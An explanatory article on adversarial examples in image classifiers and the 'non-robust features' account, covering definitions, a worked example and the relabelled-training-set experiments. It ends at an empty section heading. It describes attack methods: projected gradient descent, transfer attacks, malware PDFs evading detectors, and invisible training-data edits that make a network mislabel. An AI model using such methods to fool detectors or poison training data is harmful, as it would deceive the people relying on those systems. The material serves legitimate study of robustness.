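# Non-robust features and the fragility of classifiers for clear human categories

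## Background on classifiers, adversarial examples and clear categories

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "dog", "ship" or "aeroplane". Since 2013 researchers have known how to make accurate classifiers confuse categories that no person confuses, by changing a picture too slightly for anyone to notice. They call the changed picture an adversarial example. Researchers still disagree about why such pictures exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that classifiers rely partly on "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the category well, that people do not perceive, and that a small change to the picture can reverse.

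### Training and testing a classifier

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns a score for every category, and the category with the highest score is its answer. In a neural network, the kind of classifier that matters most here, the function contains a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training means finding good settings for them.

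People first label a large set of pictures. The training program runs the network on a batch of them and computes a loss, a number that is high when the correct labels get low scores. It then uses calculus to find which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and goes on to the next batch. After enough rounds, the network's answers mostly match the labels. Nobody specifies which patterns the network should use. As Ilyas and colleagues stress, training rewards accuracy alone, so it doesn't favor a tail or a pair of ears over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

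We can think of every possible picture as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, and its decision boundary is the set of points where its output switches from one category to another.

Researchers usually grade a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of correct answers on labelled pictures kept out of training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a CIFAR-10 network with a test accuracy of 95.2%. But the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. Mądry and Kolter's conference tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, lists this as a basic limitation of the method, since in real use the inputs come from somewhere else. Test accuracy is also an average over ordinary photographs. Almost all of the 3,072-dimensional input space consists of pictures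 that no camera would produce, and a high score is almost no guide to the network's answers there.

### Adversarial examples and their discovery

*Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), illustrates the problem with a photograph of a pig. Adding a faint pattern leaves the photograph looking exactly the same but makes the network label it "airliner". Course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, give figures for a similar demonstration. The network first labels the image "pig" with 91% confidence. After a noise-like pattern is added at 0.005 of its original strength, the network labels the image "airliner" with 99% confidence.

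The pattern looks like television static, but it is calculated, which makes it far more damaging than random noise. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the two kinds of change on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Random noise so heavy that a person can hardly read the digits still left 51% of the answers correct, while calculated changes about one sixteenth as strong left none correct.

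That paper was the first to report the phenomenon in deep neural networks, and it introduced the term "adversarial example". *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) says the researchers wanted to see what a network had learned, not to attack it. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's answer, expecting to see the object or its background change, but the changes were nearly invisible. They found such a change for every picture they tried, and they could choose the wrong answer in advance. For example, they made AlexNet, a leading network of the time, classify every photograph in a randomly selected batch as "ostrich".

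Who first discovered adversarial examples depends on what counts as one. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) follows the usual practice of crediting Szegedy and colleagues. Biggio and Roli call the usual start date a misconception, because other researchers had fooled spam filters with a few well-chosen words as early as 2004. Biggio also had a parallel result in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013), which used calculus to get malicious PDF files past several kinds of detector, including small neural networks. Against the simplest detectors, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough. The paper also made a classifier read a handwritten 3 as a 7. However, it limited changes by what an attacker could do to a file without breaking it, not by what a person would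 notice. Szegedy and colleagues showed that the changes could be nearly invisible, which is what makes the phenomenon puzzling.

### How large a change, and how to find it

Any claim about "small" changes needs a limit. Researchers call the limit a perturbation budget, write it ε (epsilon), and measure the change with one of two norms, which are ways of giving a list of numbers a single size. For a change δ with entries δ₁, δ₂ and so on:

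- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute entry. A budget of ε lets every colour value move, but none by more than ε.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, the ordinary straight-line distance between the two pictures. It allows a large change in a few places or a tiny change everywhere.

Computers usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an L-infinity budget of 8 on this scale, often written 8/255. This lets a value of 120 become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. Much smaller budgets can be enough on larger photographs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed a network's answer for a photograph of a panda by shifting each colour value by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The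 network then labelled the panda a "gibbon", as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes. An L2 budget of 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, would let an attacker move a single value by half its range, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by about 2.3/255 each.

These norms are fairly crude stand-ins for what people notice. Rotating a photograph slightly is a huge change by either norm but would hardly matter to a viewer. On MNIST the usual budget is much larger, 0.3 of the full range, because the digits are practically black and white and stay readable. The budget is a convenient way to limit changes to those that leave a person seeing the same object, so any change of answer is the classifier's mistake. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier still gets right after the worst change anyone has found within the budget.

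Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for that worst change. It keeps the classifier's parameters fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on fixed pictures.

1. Start from the original picture plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For each colour value, the gradient gives the direction in which a small move would raise the loss.
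3. Move every colour value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. If a value now lies more than ε from the original, or outside the valid colour range, put it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with θ for the parameters, y for the correct label, L for the loss and Π for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

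An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer instead. With the CIFAR-10 budget of 8, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 to generate pictures for adversarial training (training on inputs altered in this way), and 20 steps for their hardest test. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes only one step, of size ε, but in Mądry and colleagues' tests it cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%.

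PGD searches for adversarial examples, so its failure to find one does not prove that none exists. Mądry and colleagues offer some reassurance. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture that other methods using only gradients will not do much better, but acknowledge that isolated points with higher loss may exist.

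### Transfer between models

An adversarial example designed to make one model misclassify an input often causes errors in other models too. Researchers call this transfer.

Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training pictures into two disjoint halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Adversarial examples made for the first network caused the second to err on 5.9% of pictures, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes by a little over half, the second network erred on 43%, while matching random noise still caused errors on under 3%. Transfer was partial and depended heavily on the size of the change, but it was far too common to be chance. Different classifiers also tend to make the same errors on these examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave examples made for a deep network to a much simpler classifier, the two gave the same wrong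 answer in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong.

Because adversarial examples transfer between models, an attacker does not need access to the target. Biggio and colleagues trained substitute detectors on only 100 files, labelled by querying the real detector, and attacks built on the substitutes worked almost as well as attacks built with full knowledge. Transfer is also probably the most informative fact about why adversarial examples exist, because a quirk of one network should not fool another network trained on different pictures.

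### The boundary people draw and the boundary a network learns

People can easily tell a pig from an airliner. One could invent borderline cases, perhaps by combining the two, but the altered photograph isn't one of them. Any viewer would see a pig, yet the photograph lies on the airliner side of the network's decision boundary.

The boundary a classifier learns depends on how training went, and it need not match the boundary of the human concept, which lies where competent people would start to hesitate or disagree. For a distinction like pig and airliner, the human boundary hardly matters because the clear cases lie so far apart (the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls such distinctions "crisp"). The classifier's boundary can still pass very close to an ordinary photograph of a pig.

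Ordinary training does not prevent this. Mądry and colleagues illustrate why with two groups of dots that a straight line separates perfectly. If a small box around each dot represents the changes that the budget allows, the same line cuts through several of the boxes. A line that avoided every box would have to bend much more, but the training loss is computed only on the dots. Biggio and colleagues made the related observation that a finite training set gives little evidence about regions with no training examples, so the classifier's score there can take more or less any value.

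Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers with excellent test results had not learned the true concepts behind the labels. They compared these classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up only from the expected viewpoint. Mądry and colleagues judge the network less harshly in their MIT notes. They argue that it met its training objective, which didn't include an adversary, and that the mistake is to expect it to learn people's notion of similarity without being trained to. The two views are compatible but suggest different fixes, and on the second view the obvious fix is to change the objective.

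Before 2019, most explanations treated the odd position of the learned boundary as some kind of accident. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that wrong answers lie in extremely rare pockets, spread through the space as densely as the rational numbers among the reals, so ordinary testing almost never finds one. Related accounts blamed overfitting, in which a network fits the accidents of a finite training sample. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such accidents should differ between networks, which makes it hard to explain why an example that fools one network often fools others. They also found that pooling the answers of twelve networks barely helped, with errors still at 91.1%. They blamed excessive linearity instead. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs with weights of average size m, and an attacker shifts every input by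 ε in the harmful direction, the total changes by εmn, which grows with n even though no single input changes by more than ε. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and an ε of 8/255, the change is about 9.6, easily enough to exceed a typical score. Consistent with this, a simple linear classifier's error rate in telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% under attack. Other theorists appealed to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where even a small region of errors can lie within a short distance of nearly every point. Ilyas and colleagues found that these theories often failed to match how networks behave in practice. They also objected to the common assumption that engineers could remove the weakness without affecting what makes the networks accurate.

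The same gap between a clear concept and a learned boundary could matter for AI systems meant to accept correction from an overseer, the person or group who judges their behaviour. Such a system is corrigible if it keeps the overseer informed and able to correct it or shut it down. Even if people can easily tell whether behaviour is corrigible, a classifier trained to recognise it would learn its own boundary, which might not match their judgement.

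## What a non-robust feature is

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that takes a picture and returns a number. This is much broader than the everyday sense, in which a feature of a picture is something like a tail or a wing. Both a function that measures how furry a picture looks and a sum of a thousand pixel values with arbitrary weights count as features.

### The definitions

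The definitions are simplest for two categories, with a label y of +1 for dogs, say, and −1 for aeroplanes. Ilyas and colleagues first shift and rescale each feature f so that it has a mean of zero and a variance of one over the data. Otherwise anyone could make a feature look ten times as predictive by multiplying it by ten. They call f ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

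The symbol 𝔼 is the average over labelled pictures from the data source. The product is positive whenever f has the same sign as the label, so the average is high if f is usually positive for dogs and negative for aeroplanes. When the two categories are equally common, this average is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no correlation.

A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

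$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes the budget allows, and "inf" means the lowest value any of them can produce. The attacker knows the label and can pick a different change for each picture.

A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more. Its average under attack is therefore negative, so the attacker can make the evidence favor the wrong category, not just erase it. A feature's usefulness can change with the source of the pictures, and its robustness with the size and type of the attacker's budget, so it makes little sense to call a pattern non-robust without specifying the budget.

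### Why ordinary training treats the two kinds alike

Ilyas and colleagues describe a classifier as a weighted vote. It multiplies each feature by a weight w, adds up the results together with a constant b, and answers according to the sign of the total. In a deep network, the features are the outputs of the last layer before the final scores. The simplest loss for such a classifier is the negative of the average agreement between the total and the label, which splits into separate terms:

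$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\Big(b+\sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\Big] = -b\,\mathbb{E}[y]-\sum_f w_f\,\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)]$$

Each feature affects the loss only through its usefulness, so a tail has no advantage over an equally useful texture that a tiny change can reverse. Losses used in practice are more complicated, but ordinary training also computes them on unaltered pictures, so they don't penalize fragility.

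### A worked example

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduces a data source simple enough that we can work all of this out by hand. In the version below, each "picture" has 1,001 values, and its label y is equally likely to be +1 or −1. One value, the clear cue, equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other 1,000 values are noisy pixels, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0.1·y and a standard deviation of 1.

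Guessing the label y from the sign of one noisy pixel is right only 54% of the time. But the noise in different pixels is independent, so averaging all 1,000 shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√1000, or about 0.032, while the mean stays at 0.1·y. The mean is then more than three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time.

To find the usefulness of the pixel average, we rescale it to a variance of one. Its variance over both categories is 0.1² + 1/1000 = 0.011, so its standard deviation is about 0.105 and its usefulness is 0.1/0.105, or about 0.95. The clear cue already has a variance of one, and its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. By this measure, the pixel average is slightly more useful.

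Suppose an attacker can shift every value by up to 0.2. Moving each pixel by 0.2 against the label changes its mean from 0.1·y to −0.1·y, the mean it would have for the other category. The same shift lowers the clear cue's usefulness by 0.2 but never changes its sign.

| Feature | Accuracy alone | Usefulness | Accuracy after the shift | Usefulness after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cue | 95% | 0.90 | 95% | 0.70 |
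| One noisy pixel | 54% | 0.10 | 46% | −0.10 |
| Average of 1,000 pixels | 99.9% | 0.95 | 0.1% | −0.95 |

A shift of 0.2 would be hard to spot in any one pixel, where the noise is five times as large. It does so much damage because the shifts all move the average in the same direction. With a smaller budget of 0.05, the average would keep a usefulness of about 0.48 and count as robust.

No classifier can be both very accurate and robust on data like these. Tsipras and colleagues proved that one with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs gets at most 19% right under this attack. The clear cue is right only 95% of the time, so a classifier that reaches 99% must usually follow the pixels when the two disagree. After the attack, they disagree in about 95% of cases, and in those cases the pixels indicate the wrong class. The paper also shows that ordinary training produces a fragile classifier. If the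 pixels are slightly more informative than in this example, a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) reaches over 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs but less than 1% under attack.

### Two ways to build a non-robust feature

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) explored what such features might look like in real pictures by studying linear features, which are weighted sums of the values in the picture. If the data have a mean of zero, the rescaled feature is f(x) = aᵀx/σ, where a is the list of weights and σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the data.

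Because f is linear, f(x + δ) = f(x) + f(δ), and the attacker's contribution separates from the picture's:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] = \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] + \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,a^{T}\delta\right] = \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\sigma}$$

The label drops out in the last step because the attacker may use −δ whenever δ is allowed. The quantity ‖a‖\* is the dual norm of the weights, which is the most that a change of size one can move the weighted sum. For an L-infinity budget, it is the sum of the absolute weights, since the attacker moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction. For an L2 budget, it is the ordinary length of a.

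Robust usefulness is therefore correlation minus a sensitivity term. In the worked example, the absolute weights sum to 1 for both the clear cue and the pixel average. But σ is 1 for the clear cue and only 0.105 for the average, so the same shift subtracts 0.2 from the clear cue's correlation and about 1.9 from the average's. A linear feature is fragile if it varies little across ordinary pictures compared with how far an attacker can push it.

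Goh measured the usefulness and robustness of a standard set of linear patterns, the singular vectors computed from CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. Patterns of fine detail were less useful and less robust than coarse ones. None seemed both useful and non-robust, so Goh combined the patterns to build features that were.

One way to construct a non-robust feature is to combine many weak cues. Goh took every pattern below a certain level of robustness, gave each the sign of its correlation with the label, and added them up. The pixel average is built the same way, and Goh considers this kind of feature closest in spirit to what Ilyas and colleagues meant.

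The other way to make a non-robust feature is to mix noise into a good cue. Suppose the worked example had another 1,000 pixels of pure noise, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their average carries no information about the label, but an attacker can push it far outside its usual range. Suppose we rescale that average to a variance of one, add a fifth of it to the clear cue, and rescale the sum. The mixture has a usefulness of 0.88, but shifting each pixel by 0.2 can reduce that to about −0.55. The mixture is therefore a useful, non-robust feature, even though all its information about the label comes from a robust cue.

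Goh called this a flaw in the definition. It is a serious one because the two recipes have different consequences. An attack on pooled cues reverses real evidence, so a classifier that stopped using them would lose accuracy. An attack on a contaminated cue changes only the noise, and removing that noise would raise the cue's usefulness from 0.88 back to 0.90.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition permits contaminated features but argue that their experiments rule them out as the explanation. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point to classifiers trained on pictures that had been altered toward a wrong category and labeled with it. If the alterations had moved only noise, the classifiers would have learned the wrong categories from the intact robust cues and failed on ordinary pictures, but they did not fail. Goh agreed that the experiment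 separates the two cases, which he found surprising, and said that finding a definition that also separates them is an open problem.

Later theorists have built models resembling each recipe. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) gives each category one robust and one non-robust pattern, and puts the non-robust one in far more patches of the picture. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) likewise makes robust features strong and non-robust ones weak but more numerous, which it describes as an approximation. *Feature Purification* (2020) is closer to contamination. In its theory, ordinary training leaves small "dense mixtures" in the network's weights. As *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) explains, each unit learns one pattern strongly and picks up a little of many others, and an attacker can exploit the sum of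 those small parts.

### Is the definition vacuous?

Nakkiran (2019) made a more basic objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, arguing that every data distribution has non-robust features by this definition, so finding one reveals nothing about the data. This is because every robust feature f has a non-robust counterpart f′ that agrees with it on all the data.

Such a twin is easy to construct in the worked example. On ordinary inputs, the clear cue is always +1 or −1. Let f′ equal the clear cue at those two values and have the opposite sign everywhere else. Since f′ matches the clear cue on ordinary inputs, its usefulness is also 0.90. But the slightest nudge to the cue reverses the sign of f′, so any budget above zero is enough to flip it. Few people would expect a network to learn f′, but the definition includes it because it admits every function.

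*The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) describes a milder version of the same dependence on the choice of function. Suppose all the information about the label lies along a single direction in the data, and the allowed changes cannot move a picture along it. This direction is a perfectly robust feature. But if we rotate the coordinates, each one contains a little of the signal mixed with irrelevant variation. Someone who examined the coordinates one at a time could easily conclude that the data contained predictive but non-robust features.

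In their reply to Nakkiran, Ilyas and colleagues defend their main thesis but do not address the objection that their definition is vacuous. Their answer to Goh, that the experiments establish more than the definition expresses, also applies here. An artificial function like f′ has no bearing on the experiments, which concern patterns that real networks learned and that other networks then learned from the altered pictures. This seems a good defence of the claim about networks, but it does little for the definition, which can't by itself support any conclusion about a dataset.

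Researchers avoid the problem by narrowing the set of functions that count as features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) counts only the units in the last hidden layer of a trained network. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) restrict the term to "data features", which must correlate with the data distribution, and extend the definitions to many categories. That restriction alone would not exclude f′, which correlates with the data as strongly as the clear cue does. In practice, Crawford and colleagues identify data features by checking whether an attack on one network transfers to others trained from different random starting points.

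The most principled choice of functions is probably the one in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022). The neural tangent kernel is a formula that describes how an extremely wide network of a given design learns. It splits the trained network's output into a sum of separate functions, and Tsilivis and Kempe tested each one as a feature. Many of the first 100 were useful but non-robust. Goh's plot had shown none, but the two results are compatible because Goh's patterns came from the pictures alone, while the kernel's functions also depend on the labels and the network's design.

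Tsilivis and Kempe also measured features by their accuracy instead of their correlation with the label. The choice can matter. Under attack, the clear cue's correlation in the worked example drops from 0.90 to 0.70, but its accuracy stays at 95%. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) compares two other tests. One is based on whether an attacker can shift the categories' means, and the other on whether the attacker can make their whole distributions nearly coincide. A feature can pass either test and fail the other. For example, if one category always has the value 0 and the other is split between −5 and +5, the means are identical, but no small change would make the categories hard to tell apart.

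### Predictive, fragile and imperceptible

The abstract of the 2019 paper describes non-robust features as highly predictive, yet "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". The paper's formulas cover only prediction and fragility, and human perception matters only in setting the budget, which limits how much an input may be changed. If a change too small to alter a viewer's answer reverses a feature, the viewer can't have been relying mainly on that feature. This partly justifies the "thus", but it doesn't show that people are unaware of the feature, or that every pattern they miss is fragile.

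Fragile patterns are not always predictive. The average of pure-noise pixels is as fragile as anything in the worked example, but its usefulness is zero. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) reports a real case, from a task where a model learns what belongs to a single category. Crawford and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples that alter predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit one model's blind spots, but they expect the two to form a spectrum.

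A pattern can also be predictive and nearly invisible but not have been shown to be fragile. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports on networks trained and tested on photographs filtered to keep only the finest detail. People could see almost nothing in these photographs, but the networks reached over 50% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The paper suggests that this detail is probably related to the features Ilyas and colleagues found. That is plausible, but the accuracy figure does not measure how well the detail holds up under attack. Networks still reached over 30% with the opposite filter, which left simple blobs of color that people could see clearly but not recognize as anything.

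"Fragile" here refers only to the worst change an attacker can find, so a fragile feature might still survive blur or poor contrast. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested this on five collections of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. On tissue images, corruptions of this kind cut a normally trained network's accuracy from 88.55% to 24.89%, while the accuracy of a network trained to resist attacks fell from 76.08% to 45.78%. The attack-resistant network handled the corruptions better in four of the five collections, so the two kinds of fragility usually occurred together. The exception was a pneumonia dataset, where even a network trained only on non-robust features did well on corrupted images. The corruptions were artificial, and images from another hospital might give a different result.

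"Imperceptible" may be the loosest of the three words. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, each pushed towards a different wrong category, and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. With changes of at most 2 on the 0–255 scale and no time limit, people picked the version pushed towards the named category on 52% of trials, a tiny but statistically reliable effect, since chance would give 50%. A neural network that had played no part in making the changes chose in line with the changes 85.3% of the time.

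An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people and networks agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and that agreement fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and answer options. It did not test the same pairs of subtly altered photographs, so it doesn't refute the later result, but it is a good reason to give little weight to two percentage points. In any case, Veerabadran and colleagues' participants made few mistakes when asked directly what an altered photograph showed, even with changes of 16. It is safer to claim that reversing non-robust features barely changes which category people choose, whether or not they can detect any trace of the change.

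## The experiments that trained classifiers on relabelled images

The definition of a non-robust feature leaves open whether real photographs contain such features and whether networks use them. Ilyas and colleagues investigated both questions by editing the training data. They built four new versions of a training set, trained ordinary networks on each, and tested them on the unedited test pictures. If a network trained on only one kind of feature still recognises ordinary photographs, that kind of feature must carry real information about the categories.

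The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet photographs into nine broad categories such as dog, bird and insect.

### Building the relabelled sets

Two of the four sets consist of adversarial examples with new labels. The recipe is as follows:

1. Train a standard network on the original pictures in the ordinary way. The paper used a ResNet-50, a common design for image classifiers.
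2. Choose a target category for each training picture. For the random-target set, draw it at random from all the categories. For the fixed-target set, always take the next category in the list, going back to the start after the last one.
3. Use projected gradient descent to push the picture towards the target. On CIFAR-10 this took 100 steps of size 0.1 within an L2 budget of 0.5. The budget for Restricted ImageNet was 3.
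4. Save the altered picture with the target category as its label, and discard the true label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the saved pairs, then test it on the original test pictures with their true labels.

In symbols, with C for the standard network, L for its loss and t for the target, step 3 looks for

$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L_C(x', t)$$

Ilyas and colleagues illustrate the idea with a dog relabelled as a cat. Under the fixed-target rule on CIFAR-10, a dog is relabelled as a frog, because "frog" follows "dog" in the list of classes. Before the attack, the picture's robust and non-robust features both indicate a dog. Afterwards, a person still sees the same dog, but the standard network classifies it as a frog. The attack's budget was too small to reverse the robust features, so it must have worked through more fragile ones. The altered picture then enters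 the new training set labelled "frog", as does every other dog picture, while altered pictures of deer are labelled "dog".

If the new network labels an ordinary test photograph of a dog "dog", it is relying on non-robust features. In its training images, the visible features of dogs appeared only under the label "frog", and the non-robust features of dogs appeared only in the altered photographs of deer labelled "dog".

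To a person, every label in the fixed-target set looks wrong. In the random-target set, the labels are unrelated to what the pictures show, so about one CIFAR-10 picture in ten keeps its true label by chance.

The new networks did far better than chance on the original test sets:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
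| Fixed-target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less clear. The paper lists 203 ImageNet categories that the dataset draws on, and 118 of them are kinds of dog, so dogs probably make up more than half the test set, and a network that always answered "dog" would score fairly well. The fixed-target set gives a network no reason to do that, since every dog image in it has another label, but CIFAR-10 is still the clearer measure.

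To check whether they had tuned their training settings to suit the CIFAR-10 test pictures, the researchers also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set that others had collected later. The random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-target network 44%, so tuning can't explain much of the result.

### Why the fixed-target result is stronger evidence

In the random-target set, visible features don't initially help predict the label. But the attack may shift them slightly towards the target, and a network with little else to learn from could use that shift (researchers call this leakage). Leakage can't explain the results from the fixed-target set, because there the visible features strongly predict the assigned label, and a network that relied on them would misclassify ordinary images.

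The earlier worked example, with its clear cue and 1,000 noisy pixels, has only two categories, so the fixed target is always the opposite category. Shifting every value by 0.2 towards the target makes the pixel average match the new label 99.9% of the time. The clear cue keeps its sign, so it matches the new label only 5% of the time. A network could learn to reverse the cue and get 95% of the relabelled training pictures right, but it would then be right on only 5% of ordinary inputs. A network that scores well on ordinary inputs after this training must therefore have relied mostly on the pixels.

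Ilyas and colleagues measured how much the fixed-target network relied on each kind of feature by grading it against two sets of labels. It scored 43.7% against the true labels, where a match indicates reliance on non-robust features. It scored 16.2% against shifted labels, under which a dog counts as a frog and a match indicates reliance on visible features.

They also repeated the construction with an adversarially trained network in step 1. Small changes rarely alter such a network's answer, so the attack adds little non-robust evidence for the new label. The new network scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. It had learned to call dogs frogs, as a person taught from those labels would. This is probably the most convincing check in the paper, because it rules out the idea that wrongly labelled photographs teach the right categories regardless of what the attack put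 into them.

Other researchers have reproduced the main result. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Goh and Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, each rebuilt the experiment independently, and that no replication attempt had failed. In 2026, Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a random-target set and 33.4% with a fixed-target set.

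The balance between the two kinds of feature varies, though. Nakkiran ran the fixed-target experiment with larger budgets and only ten attack steps, and one of the two versions reversed the preference:

| Fixed-target set for CIFAR-10 | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, standard network, L2 budget 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, adversarially trained network | 5.8% | 65.5% |
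| Nakkiran, standard network, L2 budget 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, standard network, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |

In the L-infinity version, the network followed the visible features more often than the non-robust ones, so networks do not always prefer non-robust features when the two conflict. The non-robust features still clearly had an effect. The true category got 23.7% of the answers, but it would have got only about 7% if the answers that missed the shifted label had been spread evenly over the other nine categories.

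Nakkiran also pointed out that the fixed-target pictures could mislead a network even with their true labels restored, so that a dog pushed towards "frog" is again labelled "dog". The labels would be correct and the pictures would look normal, but a network trained on them should learn to connect the frog pattern with the word "dog", and so call ordinary frogs dogs. This is the original experiment with the category names shifted by one place, so the 43.7% figure applies here too. Someone able to make imperceptible changes to every training picture could make the network give the shifted answer that often, and a person who checked the pictures and labels would find nothing wrong.

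### The robustified set and its control

If non-robust features cause the fragility, ordinary training on data without them should produce a more robust network. Nobody knows how to delete a feature from a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues filtered the data with an adversarially trained network, which they assumed relies mostly on robust features.

Let g(x) be the list of outputs from that network's last layer before the final scores. For each training picture x, the researchers drew another training picture at random, whatever its category. They then altered the drawn picture, in 1,000 steps of gradient descent on CIFAR-10, until the network's internal outputs for it were close to those for x:

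$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

The result, x_r, went into the robustified set with x's label.

Suppose x is a frog and the randomly chosen picture is a ship. The altered ship has the frog's values for every feature that the adversarially trained network uses, and looks related to the label "frog". Features that this network does not use should keep the values they had in the ship. Because the ship was chosen at random, those values have no correlation with the label "frog", so they would not help a classifier with ordinary training predict it. The argument assumes that the descent does not change the unused features, which is hard to guarantee.

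For the control, the researchers followed the same procedure but used a standard network for g. The altered ship still looks mostly like a ship but is labelled "frog".

They trained an ordinary network on each set, then attacked each network on the original CIFAR-10 test images. The last two columns of the table show robust accuracy at two L2 perturbation budgets.

| Training | Ordinary test accuracy | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
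|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original set | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original set | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robustified set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The robustified and control networks have similar accuracy on ordinary pictures but differ greatly in robustness. The two training sets differ only in which network supplied g, so the editing procedure alone can't explain the robustness. The results also held when the researchers trained networks of other designs on the same sets, so the pictures don't just encode the first network's parameters.

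The pictures in the control set look mislabelled, like those in the random-target set, yet a network trained on them classified 87.68% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Engstrom and colleagues call this a perfect example of a network doing well without any information that people would find meaningful.

The robustified network was much more robust than an ordinarily trained one, but much less robust than the adversarially trained network whose features it was meant to learn. Using up to 2,500 attack steps and a different loss lowered its accuracy by at most two percentage points, so its robustness was not an artefact of a weak attack. However, Crawford and colleagues found only 2.0% robust accuracy for their version at a larger L-infinity budget of 8/255.

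Ilyas and colleagues traced part of the shortfall to the edited pictures. At the smaller budget, robust accuracy was 77.33% on the robustified training pictures, 62.49% on new pictures edited the same way, and about 48% on ordinary test pictures. The network had partly memorised its training set, and what it learned carried over imperfectly to unedited pictures.

### The transfer test with five architectures

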